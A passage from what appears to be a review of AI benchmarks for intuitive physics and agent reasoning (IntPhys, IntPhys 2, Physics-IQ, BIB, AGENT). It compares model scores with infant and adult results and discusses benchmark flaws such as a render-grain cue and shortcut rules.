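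The timing of the surprise could have exposed the problem. In the hidden events, the grain changes seconds before the screen falls and reveals the wrong number of objects. A model that had object permanence should show surprise when the screen falls. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues plotted the error of their own model, AVJ-WM, it jumped earlier, at the join where the grain changes.

They then repaired the benchmark. Wherever a pixel in the impossible video was within three brightness steps of the matching pixel in the possible video, they replaced it with the matching pixel. This left the physical event as the only difference between the two videos, and scores fell sharply.

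| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large | 70.3 | 58.4 |
| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4 | 64.6 |
| JEP-AV, large | 98.4 | 69.3 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 |

Villar-Corrales and colleagues trained the network JEP-AV on both video and sound, and AVJ-WM uses its output to predict what comes next. Their models' scores fell as much as those of the other models.

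With this many pairs, guessing would score within about one point of 50 percent, so even the lowest repaired score reflects some ability. The models did best on continuity, where the huge V-JEPA 2 scored 83 percent, compared with 53 percent on shape.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues did not rerun the original V-JEPA on the repaired videos, so nobody knows how much of its 98 percent score came from understanding physics. Their results for similar models suggest that the true figure is well below 98 percent. The claims about 128 hours of video and about matching human volunteers need new tests for the same reason. In the comparison with volunteers, a model that could detect the join had a clue that they did not have.

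Evidence that networks learn permanence comes from InfLevel-lab as well as IntPhys. InfLevel-lab consists of real film, so it has no render grain to switch. On its permanence test, V-JEPA beat the untrained networks by about 20 points, and V-JEPA 2.1 reached 80.6 percent in 2026. Garrido's general argument, that a network can learn something about permanence without built-in objects, therefore still holds in a weaker form. There was never much evidence that networks learn solidity, and every model that Villar-Corrales and colleagues tried on InfLevel-lab's solidity and gravity tests scored between 46.9 and 52.7 percent, no better than guessing.

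### People and models on IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 before anyone had reported the join, because scores on IntPhys had become too high to separate good models from better ones. The original V-JEPA scored 98 percent on IntPhys but 54 percent on the main set of IntPhys 2. Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, fell from 85 percent to 49. The new scenes are harder, but the join probably also accounts for part of the drop, since a model that relied on it in IntPhys could not do so in IntPhys 2.

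The added difficulty hardly affects people. Three volunteers rated each video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), after watching ten ordinary videos to get used to the simulator. Their majority vote was correct for about 96 percent of the videos in the main set. The next table shows percent accuracy by principle, first with the fixed camera and then with the moving camera.

| Principle | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | V-JEPA 2 |
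|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 100 / 99 | 64 / 59 | 60 / 57 |
| Immutability | 97 / 90 | 60 / 64 | 56 / 59 |
| Continuity | 99 / 94 | 55 / 55 | 58 / 75 |
| Solidity | 96 / 95 | 56 / 56 | 46 / 59 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal language model from Google, scored highest among the models that answer in words, and V-JEPA 2 scored highest among those that predict video. As with IntPhys, people judged single videos while V-JEPA 2 had the easier task of ranking pairs, so the real gap between them is wider than the table shows.

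V-JEPA 2's 75 percent on continuity with a moving camera is probably mostly luck. The figure comes from the best of several runs, and the categories are small. The main set has 240 videos each for permanence, immutability and continuity, and 292 for solidity, according to *From Priors to Perception* (2026). Continuity therefore has 120 pairs, split between the two kinds of camera. Villar-Corrales and colleagues later tested the same network after choosing its settings on a separate set of practice videos. It scored 59 percent on continuity overall, compared with about 67 percent in the earlier results. With only 120 pairs, a model that guessed would often score anywhere from 41 to 59 percent.

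Until late 2025, no type of model did much better. Khoja and Hiscott wrote in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025) that the best models were only slightly above chance on IntPhys 2. They would not be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large improvements, because general progress tends to raise scores on many tests at once.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores from a year later of 77.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6 percent for Google's Gemini-4 Argon, both of which had to judge single videos. The scores come from a public dashboard. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center runs every model on the same tests itself, so differences between models do not come from developers' different methods.

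These scores reverse the ranking of early 2025, when V-JEPA was well ahead of the multimodal language models. The language models now lead by about 20 points on IntPhys 2. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, its successor and their own models, all of them scored between 47 and 54 percent.

The two groups differ in too many ways for this to show that language helps. The frontier language models are far larger, were trained on far more data, and can work through a question in many steps before they answer. Some may also have been trained on the test itself, because Bordes and colleagues published the main set with its answers, and anything public can end up in training data.

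To guard against that, they withheld the answers to another 344 videos, all with moving cameras, realistic objects and cluttered backgrounds. Developers can have their answers to these videos marked only through Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*. People score 92 percent on this set, while the best models in 2025 scored 56 percent. If GPT-6 Astra also scored in the high seventies there, contamination would be unlikely to explain its result.

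*From Priors to Perception* also reports the gap between a model's accuracy on possible and impossible videos, to reveal any bias towards calling videos possible.

### Why models fail

#### Memory and image noise

Bordes and colleagues suspected that limited memory was causing the models' errors. IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer than earlier benchmarks do, and a network that processes 16 frames at a time may no longer have any information about an object by the time it should reappear.

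AVJ-WM can help test whether short memory explains low scores on IntPhys 2, because it can use the previous 64 seconds of video and the benchmark's videos last about ten. Villar-Corrales and colleagues first confirmed that the model uses this history. They showed it eight seconds of a scene, then up to 48 seconds of unrelated footage, then the original scene again. Even after the longest interruption, its predictions for four seconds ahead were 8.4 percent more accurate than if it had never seen the scene. On IntPhys 2, it scored 49 percent. A smaller version did equally badly whether the researchers trained it on 64-second or 10-second stretches of video.

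A longer memory is therefore not enough for this kind of network, and it may be the wrong kind of memory. Remembering what a kitchen looked like helps to predict the kitchen when the camera returns to it, but keeping track of one ball behind a wall is a different task.

Small visual differences may also affect scores. In the practice set of IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues rendered each scene three times, with changes that people would probably miss, such as a cloud in a different position. Models did not always give the same answer to all three versions. Such changes could especially distort surprise scores, because V-JEPA's errors on paired videos differ so little that the effect of moving a cloud could easily be larger. Nobody has yet measured how much of the poor performance on IntPhys 2 is due to this sensitivity.

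#### What the network has seen

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports that training V-JEPA on recordings from cameras worn on young children's heads did not significantly improve its score on IntPhys 2. The experiment tested whether models might be learning from the wrong videos. Internet footage is full of cuts, captions and close-ups, while a baby sees the same few rooms and toys for months from one point of view.

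This is a fair test of whether a child's view is enough for this type of network. It does not show that a child's experience is unimportant, because the recordings capture only a small part of it. Babies also push, drop and chew things, and choose where to look. A camera records the results of these actions, but the network cannot perform them.

Adding sound did not help with basic physics either. Villar-Corrales and colleagues trained their smaller model with and without sound, and the video-only version scored about two points higher on the repaired IntPhys. More training on the same kind of material raised AVJ-WM's score on that test from 67 to 71 percent, but its score on IntPhys 2 stayed near chance.

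#### Knowledge that the model does not use

A network might contain information that something is wrong with a video, even if that information doesn't affect its surprise score or answer. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a trained classifier like the one Hristov and colleagues used on V-JEPA 2.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) applied probes to three video generators and several networks built to recognize what is in a video. On IntPhys 2, all of them scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent on single videos. Most networks of these kinds do worse when tested with surprise scores, so that method leaves some of the information in the networks unused. But even with the advantage of training on labelled examples, the probes scored about 30 points below people. Most of what people notice in these videos is either missing from the networks or present in a form that a simple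 probe can't read.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* cautions that a benchmark score alone cannot fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to model how videos change over time. A network that detects any abrupt change would pass many continuity tests, even if it were not sensitive to physics.

#### Recognition in place of reasoning

The most capable models may sometimes answer from what they know about familiar objects rather than working out what happened in the video. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found signs of this with IntPhys-X, a new benchmark that combines sight and sound. In one task, a model hears an object being struck and must choose which of two videos matches. Gemini-4 Argon identified the right material 79 percent of the time with real recordings, but 58.5 percent of the time with artificial pairs that were identical except for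 the material. People scored over 90 percent on both. The researchers suggest that the model relies on how recognizable objects usually sound and does worse when that knowledge doesn't apply.

Another IntPhys-X task resembles the shell game, in which a ball is hidden under one of three cups. The task first shows the cups moving and pairs each kind of move with a distinctive sound. It then plays a new series of sounds without pictures, and the model has to choose the image that shows where everything ends up. The ball stays under its cup the whole time, so a correct answer requires assuming that the hidden ball still exists and following each move in order. People were right 84 percent of the time. Gemini-4 Argon scored 51 percent, and no other model beat chance.

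The same model did better when the order of steps didn't matter. In one task, sounds stand for steps on a grid, and counting each type of sound gives the final position. The model scored 61 percent on this task, and 76 percent when the researchers hinted that counting was enough. It could evidently count the sounds but did not reliably use that method without the hint.

Failing the cup game doesn't prove that a model lacks object permanence, because the model also has to learn what each sound means from a short example. Villar-Corrales and colleagues concluded that linking sounds to events was the main obstacle for their own model. The game does show that a model can score 75 percent on IntPhys 2 and still be unable to follow a hidden object through a few moves from sounds alone.

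### Videos that models generate

Another way to test a model's physics is to have it generate a video and compare the result with reality. According to INSAIT's *New Benchmark “Physics-IQ” Challenges AI Video Models’ Understanding of the Physical World*, Physics-IQ uses 396 real videos of events ranging from flowing liquids to colliding solids. The model has to continue the scene, and its score reflects how closely the movement it generates matches the real movement. A 2026 audit revised 57.6 percent of the benchmark's samples. On a version called Physics-IQ Verified, *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 26.5 points for OpenAI's Sora 2 and 41.2 for the paper's own model, which plans the movement in a compact code before drawing it. Low scores are hard to interpret because a generator can fail at drawing as well as at physics. In the probe study, the three generators did about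 as well on IntPhys 2 as networks built for recognition, so a badly drawn video is weak evidence about what the generator has learned.

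## Tests of goals, preferences, and efficient and instrumental action

Objects in the physics tests move because something has dropped, pushed or rolled them, but the figure in an agent test moves by itself, and the viewer has to work out its goal. Gandhi and colleagues published one such benchmark, BIB, in 2021, and Shu and colleagues published another, AGENT, the same year. Both teams adapted experiments with infants and tried to rule out shortcuts, which are simple rules that give the right answer without the ability that the test should measure.

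BIB's videos show a flat ten-by-ten grid from above. The agents, objects and tools are plain coloured shapes, so a viewer can recognize an agent mainly by how it behaves. AGENT's videos show animated 3D scenes with walls, ramps, platforms and gaps in the floor, so its agents have to climb and jump as well as go around obstacles.

BIB and AGENT also use "trial" differently. In BIB, a trial is one short video, and nine trials make an episode. In AGENT, a trial is a complete set of familiarization and test videos.

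### The five tasks in BIB

#### A favourite object or a favourite place

BIB's preference task follows Woodward's experiment with the ball and the bear. In all eight familiarization trials, an agent starts from the same square and goes to the same one of two objects, each of which stays in roughly the same part of the grid. The test trial swaps the objects. The agent takes a new path to the same object in the expected ending, and the old path to the other object in the unexpected ending. A system that had learned only where the agent goes, or that found any new path surprising, would find the expected ending more surprising.

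If an agent goes to a heart in the top left corner in all eight familiarization trials, this is equally good evidence that it prefers hearts and that it prefers that corner. To choose between these explanations, the viewer has to assume that agents want objects rather than places, as Woodward's infants seem to have done. A network could learn this assumption from BIB's training videos, where agents keep choosing the same object wherever it appears.

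The designers also placed the objects so that the favourite was not consistently nearer to the agent or farther away. Otherwise, a system could have passed by always predicting that the agent would go to the nearest object.

#### Whose preference it is

In the multi-agent task, an agent again keeps choosing one object, but now the objects appear all over the grid. In the test trial, either the same agent or a new one approaches an object. One agent's preference doesn't predict another's, so the viewer should have firm expectations only about the familiar agent.

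BIB tests this by keeping the ending the same and changing the agent. When both agents go to the first agent's favourite object, a good model should be more surprised by the new agent, about which it had no expectation. When both go to the object the first agent rejected, it should be more surprised by the first agent. A system that had learned only that every agent prefers the same object would be equally surprised by both agents and score at chance. A system that found every new agent surprising would be right when the agents go to the favourite and wrong when they go to the rejected object.

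#### A favourite out of reach

Another task tests what a viewer expects when an agent cannot get what it wants. The familiarization trials show an agent choosing one object over another in many different places. The test has two endings, and in both the agent goes to the object it had rejected. In one, black barriers enclose the preferred object. In the other, nothing blocks either object, so only this ending should be surprising. A system that showed surprise whenever an agent didn't choose its preferred object would respond equally to both.

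This task goes further than the closest infant study because it involves weighing a preference against an obstacle. In that 2013 experiment, cited by Gandhi and colleagues, 16-month-olds expected an agent to reach for an object in an open container rather than an identical one under a lid. When the preferred object is blocked, Gandhi and colleagues classify a move to the other object as "no expectation", presumably because the agent might also stay where it is.

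#### The shortest route

In the efficiency task, an agent repeatedly takes the shortest route around a barrier to an object. The test trial repeats one of these scenes with the barrier gone or in a new position, and the agent should take the route that is now shortest.

BIB pairs the efficient ending with two unexpected endings, each of which rules out a different shortcut. In one, the agent retraces its exact path from the familiarization, so a system that expects repetition gives the wrong answer. In the other, the object starts closer, so the agent's inefficient path takes as long as the efficient one and a system cannot use duration as a clue.

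The comparison with an agent that had made needless detours catches systems that predict the shortest route for everybody.

#### The key, the lock and the barrier

The last task concerns instrumental action. In the familiarization trials, a green barrier keeps the agent from an object. The agent fetches a triangular key and puts it in a lock, the barrier disappears, and the agent goes to the object. A viewer who understands that the agent fetches the key to reach the object should expect it to fetch the key only when the barrier is in the way, which is Csibra's criterion for an instrumental action.

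The test has three versions. In the first, there is no green barrier, and the agent goes either straight to the object (expected) or to the key (unexpected). The second has the same two endings, but a green barrier is present and blocks nothing. In the third, the agent goes to the key in both endings, which makes sense only in the one where the barrier blocks the object.

The table compares the rules that a system might have learned.

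| Rule | No barrier | Harmless barrier | Blocking barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents always fetch the key | wrong | wrong | chance |
| Agents always go straight to the object | right | right | chance |
| Agents fetch the key when they see a green barrier | right | wrong | chance if both videos show a barrier |
| Agents fetch the key when the barrier blocks the object | right | right | right |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on the three versions. A system that always predicted that the agent goes straight to the object would therefore score about 83 percent without modeling what the key is for. Only the version with the blocking barrier exposes this rule, so its score deserves more attention than the average.

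### Training on the parts

Each of these tasks has 1,000 test episodes, with one expected and one unexpected ending per episode. A second test set uses shapes that do not appear in training. The training set has 28,000 episodes, or 252,000 short videos. It covers four simpler tasks, none of which matches a test task.

| Training task | Episodes | What the videos show | What the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
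| Single object | 10,000 | an agent travels to the only object, around any barriers | there are two objects, or the barriers change between trials |
| Preference without travel | 10,000 | an agent keeps choosing one of two objects right beside it | the objects are farther away |
| Several agents | 4,000 | a new agent replaces the first partway through and goes to a single nearby object | there are two objects, and the new agent appears only in the test trial |
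| Enclosed agent | 4,000 | an agent uses the key to get out of a green barrier | the barrier encloses the object |

To pass the preference task, for example, a network has to combine two behaviours it was shown only separately: agents travelling across the grid and agents sticking to a favourite object.

Gandhi and colleagues designed the training this way because some earlier evaluations drew their training and test videos from the same distribution. A network can do well on such a test by learning regularities specific to those videos, so its score doesn't show how abstract its knowledge is. If a network passes BIB after training only on the parts, it has probably learned something about preferences that does not depend on one kind of scene.

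Failures are harder to interpret, because a network may have learned that agents prefer certain objects but be unable to identify those objects in longer videos. Gandhi and colleagues suggest this explanation for some of the networks they tested, since the training trials with nearby objects are shorter than the test trials.

BIB's 28,000 training episodes mainly serve to make a network familiar with the benchmark's shapes and movements, so that their novelty does not affect its test results. The team did not intend the episodes to be a network's only source of knowledge, since infants arrive at the laboratory already knowing a good deal about agents and objects. Developers may train their models on other material first or build knowledge in.

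### The four scenarios in AGENT

Shu and colleagues combined AGENT's 8,400 videos into 3,360 trials, with 1,920 for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. The test trials form 480 pairs. The trials cover four scenarios, which are divided into 13 types, and most types are designed to block a particular shortcut.

#### Goal preferences

In the familiarization video, an agent between two objects goes to one of them. In the test video, it goes either to the same object (expected) or to the other (surprising). The objects swap places in half of the test videos, so a system that expects the agent to go to the same side again cannot do well overall.

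The four types in this scenario differ in how hard the objects are to reach, and they combine two options for familiarization with two for the test. According to the summary in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), the favourite is either as easy to reach as the other object or harder to reach during familiarization. In the test, the other object is either as easy to reach as the favourite or harder to reach.

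An agent that climbs a higher wall for one object, when it could have reached another with less effort, gives better evidence of a preference than an agent that chooses between two equally easy objects. The stronger evidence matters because the viewer has seen only one choice, compared with eight in BIB.

Shu and colleagues acknowledge that a system can pass two of the types without using the agent's preferences. In these types, the object the agent did not choose earlier is harder to reach in the test, so a system that always predicts the easiest trip gets the right answer. Only the two types in which both objects are equally hard to reach in the test require the system to use the agent's earlier choice.

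#### Action efficiency

Here the familiarization video shows an agent taking an efficient path past an obstacle, for instance by jumping over a wall. In the simplest of the five types, the test video removes the obstacle, and the agent either goes straight to its goal or repeats the jump with nothing in the way, as the small circle did in the study by Gergely and colleagues.

A system could pass that type with the rule that agents jump when there is a wall and walk when there isn't. Another type therefore uses a lower wall in the test, so the agent still has to jump but a high jump is wasteful. To pass, the system has to relate the height of the jump to the height of the wall.

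In another type, the agent passes straight through a solid obstacle in the surprising ending. The straight line is the shortest path, so a system that used only distance would rate the impossible video as less surprising. But a system could get this type right without any knowledge of goals, since a ball rolling through a wall would be just as surprising.

#### Hidden obstacles

In the scenario that Shu and colleagues call unobserved constraints, the viewer has to infer an agent's surroundings from its actions. The agent takes a curved path to its goal, either jumping or swerving, while a screen hides the middle of the scene. If agents are efficient, something behind the screen must have made the detour necessary. The screen then falls, revealing an obstacle that explains the path in the expected ending and nothing that explains it in the surprising one.

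In one of the two types, the surprising ending shows an empty floor. A system could pass this type by expecting an object behind every screen, whatever the agent did. The other type prevents this by revealing an obstacle in both endings, with only one of the obstacles making the agent's path efficient.

#### Costs and rewards

The final scenario follows a 2017 study that found that ten-month-olds infer how much an agent values a goal from how hard it works to get it. This scenario has four familiarization videos, while the others have one. Each of the four shows the agent with only one object and one obstacle, so the agent does not choose between the objects until the test.

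The agent crosses a medium obstacle to reach object A but gives up when the obstacle is very difficult. It crosses an easy obstacle to reach object B but gives up at a medium one. Suppose that an agent acts only when the reward *R* from an object is greater than the cost *C* of getting to it. The videos for A then imply that

$$C_{\text{medium}} < R_A < C_{\text{high}}$$

and the videos for B imply that

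$$C_{\text{low}} < R_B < C_{\text{medium}}$$

So the reward from B is less than the effort of getting past a medium obstacle, which is less than the reward from A. In the test, both objects are present, and the viewer should expect the agent to go to A.

Counting does not help here, because the agent reaches each object once and gives up on each once. Another shortcut seems to remain, though, because object A appears with harder obstacles on average than object B. A system could learn to expect the agent to choose the object behind the taller walls, without comparing what the agent did at each wall.

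### How AGENT separates training from testing

BIB has one training set and one fixed set of test tasks. Shu and colleagues instead use the same 13 types for both training and testing, and vary which of them the model sees beforehand. They define four tests of generalization:

- The model trains on every type except one, and the test uses the missing type.
- The model trains on three scenarios, and the test uses the fourth.
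- The model trains on a single type, and the test uses the other types in the same scenario.
- The model trains on a single scenario, and the test uses the other three.

Each team describes its own approach as more demanding in some respect. Gandhi and colleagues write that AGENT's training and test sets differ in relatively minor ways. Shu and colleagues say that BIB tests whether a model can learn the concepts at all from one large training set, while their protocol for AGENT tests whether the concepts carry over between situations.

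The criticism of AGENT is fair when only one type of a scenario is missing from training, but less fair when a whole scenario is missing. A model trained on three types of the goal-preference scenario has to generalize little to handle the fourth, which differs only in the position of the harder obstacle. A model trained only on action efficiency has seen agents overcome obstacles, but it has not been trained to work out which of two objects an agent prefers. The description of BIB leaves out the recombination, which is the main source of difficulty in that benchmark.

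The teams agree that training a model from scratch on AGENT alone will not work. Shu and colleagues think a model needs some knowledge of objects and physics, and of how agents plan, that is either built in or learned elsewhere. AGENT's 1,920 training trials are also far too few to teach either subject fully.

### What only one of them tests

Both benchmarks test whether a system expects agents to want particular objects and to move efficiently towards them. They differ in other ways, and each benchmark's paper lists what the other benchmark lacks.

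Gandhi and colleagues name four abilities that only BIB tests: tracking the separate preferences of several agents, handling goals that are out of reach, understanding instrumental actions, and distinguishing efficient agents from inefficient ones. They consider these tests important because a model cannot pass them by always assuming one rational agent and one or two objects.

According to Shu and colleagues, only AGENT tests reasoning about hidden obstacles and the trade-off between cost and reward. They also note that AGENT covers a wider range of physical situations, including ramps, platforms, doors and bridges, whereas BIB has only mazes with walls.

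The lists are accurate, with one partial exception. AGENT does show agents giving up on a goal when a very high wall puts it practically out of reach, but it doesn't show them settling for their second choice, as BIB does. BIB has agents that avoid unnecessary effort, but no task in which the viewer must work out how much effort an object is worth to the agent.

The two benchmarks also suit comparisons with people of different ages. Gandhi and colleagues designed BIB so that infants could watch the same videos as the models, while Shu and colleagues checked AGENT against ratings by adults. Both teams consider the benchmarks complementary and recommend using them together.

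### The physics inside the agent tests

In *Naive psychology depends on naive physics*, Liu, Outa and Karakose-Akbiyik (2024) argue that intuitive psychology and intuitive physics could not work independently. To infer that someone shuffling across a frozen lake is nervous, for example, an observer has to know something about ice. They accept much of the evidence for the common view among psychologists that the two are separate systems. Physical and social scenes engage different regions of the brain. People with autism tend to have more difficulty with social reasoning, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, tend to have more difficulty with physical reasoning. But they also note that people with either condition can still judge what others intend and what others can see, which suggests that both groups retain the social and physical knowledge needed to understand actions.

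*How physical information is used to make sense of the psychological world* (Liu, Karakose-Akbiyik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that intuitive psychology depends on physical information. People represent an agent's body as an object and its actions as physical events, and they use physical knowledge to infer what an agent wants or knows, how hard it is trying and how much danger it is in.

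Brain scans are compatible with two distinct but connected systems. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (Liu, Lydic and colleagues, 2024), adults watched videos based on infant experiments. The left supramarginal gyrus, a brain region, responded more to unexpected physical events than to expected ones. Regions involved in directing attention responded more to unexpected events, both physical and psychological.

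The researchers put four of their scenarios in a separate category because the agent's surroundings were surprising, rather than its choice of action. In these videos, an agent passed through a wall or moved as though avoiding an obstacle that turned out not to exist. AGENT contains both kinds of event. Adults rated such videos as surprising as purely physical violations or inefficient actions. A surprise score alone, whether from a person or a model, therefore doesn't show which kind of knowledge produced it.

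Whatever the structure of the human mind, most of the tasks in the two benchmarks require some physical knowledge.

| Task | What the viewer needs to know about the physical world |
|---|---|
| BIB: favourite object | little, except that an object is the same object in a new place |
| BIB: whose preference | the same |
| BIB: favourite out of reach | solidity |
| BIB: shortest route | solidity, and which route is longer |
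| BIB: key and barrier | solidity, and that the key makes the barrier disappear |
| AGENT: goal preferences | which obstacle takes more effort, when the costs differ |
| AGENT: action efficiency | solidity, gravity where there are gaps, and how big a jump each obstacle requires |
| AGENT: hidden obstacles | solidity, and that an object behind a screen still exists |
| AGENT: costs and rewards | which obstacle takes more effort |

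Solidity, which the jumping-circle study also required, appears in five of the nine rows. V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on this principle.

The task that puts the agent's favourite object out of reach depends most on physics. Suppose a viewer who has learned the agent's preference gives the agent a 90 percent chance of choosing its favourite when nothing is in the way. The table shows, with invented numbers, the probability each of three viewers would give to the agent going to the *other* object.

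| What the viewer knows | Both objects open | Favourite enclosed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and solidity | 10% | 100% | pass |
| Solidity only | 50% | 100% | pass |
| Preference only | 10% | 10% | tie |

A viewer who doesn't know that barriers stop agents can't tell the endings apart, so it can't pass. A viewer who does know this will pass even if it has learned nothing about the agent's preference, because going to the only available object is less surprising than going to one of two. A system may therefore fail this task because it doesn't understand barriers, and passing is weak evidence that it has understood the preference.

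*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* shows how much physical knowledge goes into a full solution. The program it describes starts with the rules of BIB's world. Agents can move only between unobstructed neighbouring squares. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs $\sqrt{2}$. An agent can pick up a key in a neighbouring square and use it on a lock. When barriers enclose an object, the program removes it from the agent's possible goals and rescales the probabilities of the remaining ones. This changes the 10 percent in the first row to 100.

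A network trained on BIB's videos has to learn these rules for itself, but it doesn't need a full concept of solidity to pass the blocked-goal task. It could learn from the 10,000 single-object episodes that agents never cross black squares. That rule is enough for the task, but it would not help with a glass wall or with one object resting on another.

Researchers can partly separate the two kinds of failure by checking whether a system that fails the blocked-goal task predicts detours around barriers. The video network that Gandhi and colleagues tested predicted the shortest route around a barrier well, but it often predicted that an agent would head for an enclosed object. It had evidently learned something about how barriers affect an agent's route, but did not reliably apply it when predicting which object the agent would choose.

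## How infants and trained networks perform on the agent tests

Gandhi and colleagues published BIB in 2021 without testing it on infants. They based its expected answers on earlier experiments, most of which used live actors or animated figures seen from the front, whereas BIB shows plain shapes from above. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) then tested 11-month-olds on BIB. The infants' looking times matched the expected answers on two of the six tasks.

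### What the 11-month-olds did

Each infant watched at home over Zoom with a carer, whom the researchers asked to keep their own eyes closed. After eight familiarization videos, the infant saw both endings. Each video froze when the agent reached an object, and the picture stayed on screen until the infant looked away for two seconds or a minute passed. The experimenter who timed the looks did not know which ending was playing.

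In the first experiment, 26 infants did one or both of two tasks, the favourite object and the shortest route, with 24 sessions per task. They looked longer at the unexpected ending in both (p = .040 and p = .016). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants had no tendency to look longer at either ending, and psychologists usually treat a difference as reliable when its p-value is below .05. The test statistic reported with the second p-value does not match it, so the next experiment, which repeated both tasks, is better evidence.

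Stojnić and colleagues registered their plan for the second experiment before collecting data. In that experiment, 58 infants took part in 288 sessions, and 32 of them completed all six tasks. The experiment had six tasks because the researchers used a separate task for the agent that makes needless detours.

| Task | Sessions | Longer looking at the unexpected ending? | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite object | 48 | yes | .049 |
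| Whose preference | 49 | no, slightly shorter | .071 |
| Favourite out of reach | 47 | no | .891 |
| Shortest route, efficient agent | 47 | yes | .008 |
| Shortest route, previously inefficient agent | 49 | no | .119 |
| Key and barrier | 48 | no | .853 |

The result for favourite objects only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it appeared in both experiments. The result for efficient agents is firmer. Infants evidently attribute goals even to faceless shapes seen from above on a home computer.

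Infants' success with the shortest route also suggested to Stojnić and colleagues that the infants thought the agent could see over or through the barriers but could not cross them. Earlier studies had found that infants take account of what an agent can see. If they had thought the barriers blocked the agent's view, they would have had less reason to expect it to head for an object on the other side.

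### Why the other four tasks may have failed

In BIB's task on whether infants tie a preference to a particular agent, the new agent appears in only one of the two endings, the one that should be less surprising. New agents attract attention because they are new, and the infants did look a little longer at that ending. Earlier studies that found agent-specific preferences had shown the new agent in both endings. In BIB's version, as in the drawbridge study, novelty and surprise draw attention to opposite endings. A success would therefore have been convincing evidence that infants tie preferences to particular agents, but the failure is much weaker evidence that they don't, because the two effects may have cancelled out.

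The blocked-goal task changes the layout of the barriers between familiarization and test. Infants may have looked longer at the wrong ending because they were surprised to find an object suddenly walled in. They may also have taken the new layout for a different place, where the agent's old goal might not apply. Age could matter too, since the closest earlier study tested 16-month-olds, who were five months older.

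Infants may not have understood what the key does in the test with the key and barrier. In earlier experiments on instrumental action, infants either already knew the tool, such as a cloth with a toy on it, or had handled it first. BIB's key was unfamiliar, and the infants had not handled it. Stojnić and colleagues suggest making the tool and the object change colour when they touch, since similar changes have helped young infants recognize cause and effect.

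The results for the previously inefficient agent are harder to interpret because earlier experiments had conflicting results. In some, infants had no expectations of an agent that had made needless detours, while in others they expected it to become efficient once a new obstacle appeared. BIB changes both the number and the position of the obstacles, so it may have prompted infants to expect efficiency only weakly, or prompted only some of them to expect it.

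Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency from every agent by default, because the infants' responses to the efficient and inefficient agents did not differ reliably (p = .484). But failing to find a difference between two groups does not show that they are alike, and the infants showed no reliable surprise at the inefficient agent. The data are also consistent with infants having no expectation about agents that have behaved oddly.

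Sample size could also explain all four failures. Violation-of-expectation effects are usually small, and a test of 48 infants could easily miss one.

These results weaken the claim that BIB measures infant common sense. A network that fails the tasks on favourite objects or efficient routes fails at something 11-month-olds do with the same kind of videos. On the other tasks, the expected answers match what infants of various ages have done with other displays, and a network that passed them all would outperform the infants who watched BIB. These other tasks may still be good tests of reasoning about agents, since most adults would presumably agree with the expected answers, but they don't yet allow a comparison with infants.

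### How the trained networks score

Gandhi and colleagues tested three main networks, which they trained only on BIB's background episodes. Two predict the agent's next movement, and the third predicts the next video frame.

Later researchers tried transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Comparing Intuitions About Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) used a video transformer that also works with the agent's coordinates. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) trained one on pixels alone. This second network also trained on videos made for eight newer social tasks, but it was given only one randomly chosen familiarization trial before each prediction.

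In *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) gave their network, IRENE, more help, so it doesn't have to find the objects in the picture itself. Each BIB video comes with a data file that lists every item's type, position, colour and shape. IRENE turns this list into a graph that links the items by their spatial relations.

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. The IRENE scores come from Bortoletto and colleagues, and the rest come from Li and colleagues' published comparison.

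| Test | First three networks | Video transformer with coordinates | Transformer with pixels only | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite object | 26.3–48.3 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 48.5 |
| Whose preference | 48.3–50.3 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 74.9 |
| Favourite out of reach | 71.8–80.7 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 85.8 |
| Shortest route, old path repeated | 92.8–99.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
| Shortest route, equal duration | 99.1–99.9 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
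| Efficient or inefficient agent | 50.1–73.3 | 29.5 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Key: no barrier | 98.8–99.7 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Key: harmless barrier | 55.2–78.2 | 96.9 | 57.3 | 52.4 |
| Key: blocking barrier | 47.2–62.5 | 82.1 | 21.4 | 83.5 |

Published scores for the video transformer differ. On the test where the agent's favourite object is out of reach, Li and colleagues give 78.9 in their table and 89.8 in their text, while Bortoletto and colleagues report 85.5. The gap is wider on the blocking-barrier test, where the published scores are 82.1 and 64.2, so it is uncertain how well the network has learned what the key is for.

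None of these networks does well on every test, but a Bayesian program that starts with the rules of BIB's world scores about 95 percent or more on each.

#### The nearest object

Two of the first three networks score close to 50 percent on the favourite-object test. Gandhi and colleagues found that these two predicted, in about 70 percent of trials, that the agent would go to the closer object. This rule does not use the familiarization, and the designers intended that following it would not improve the score.

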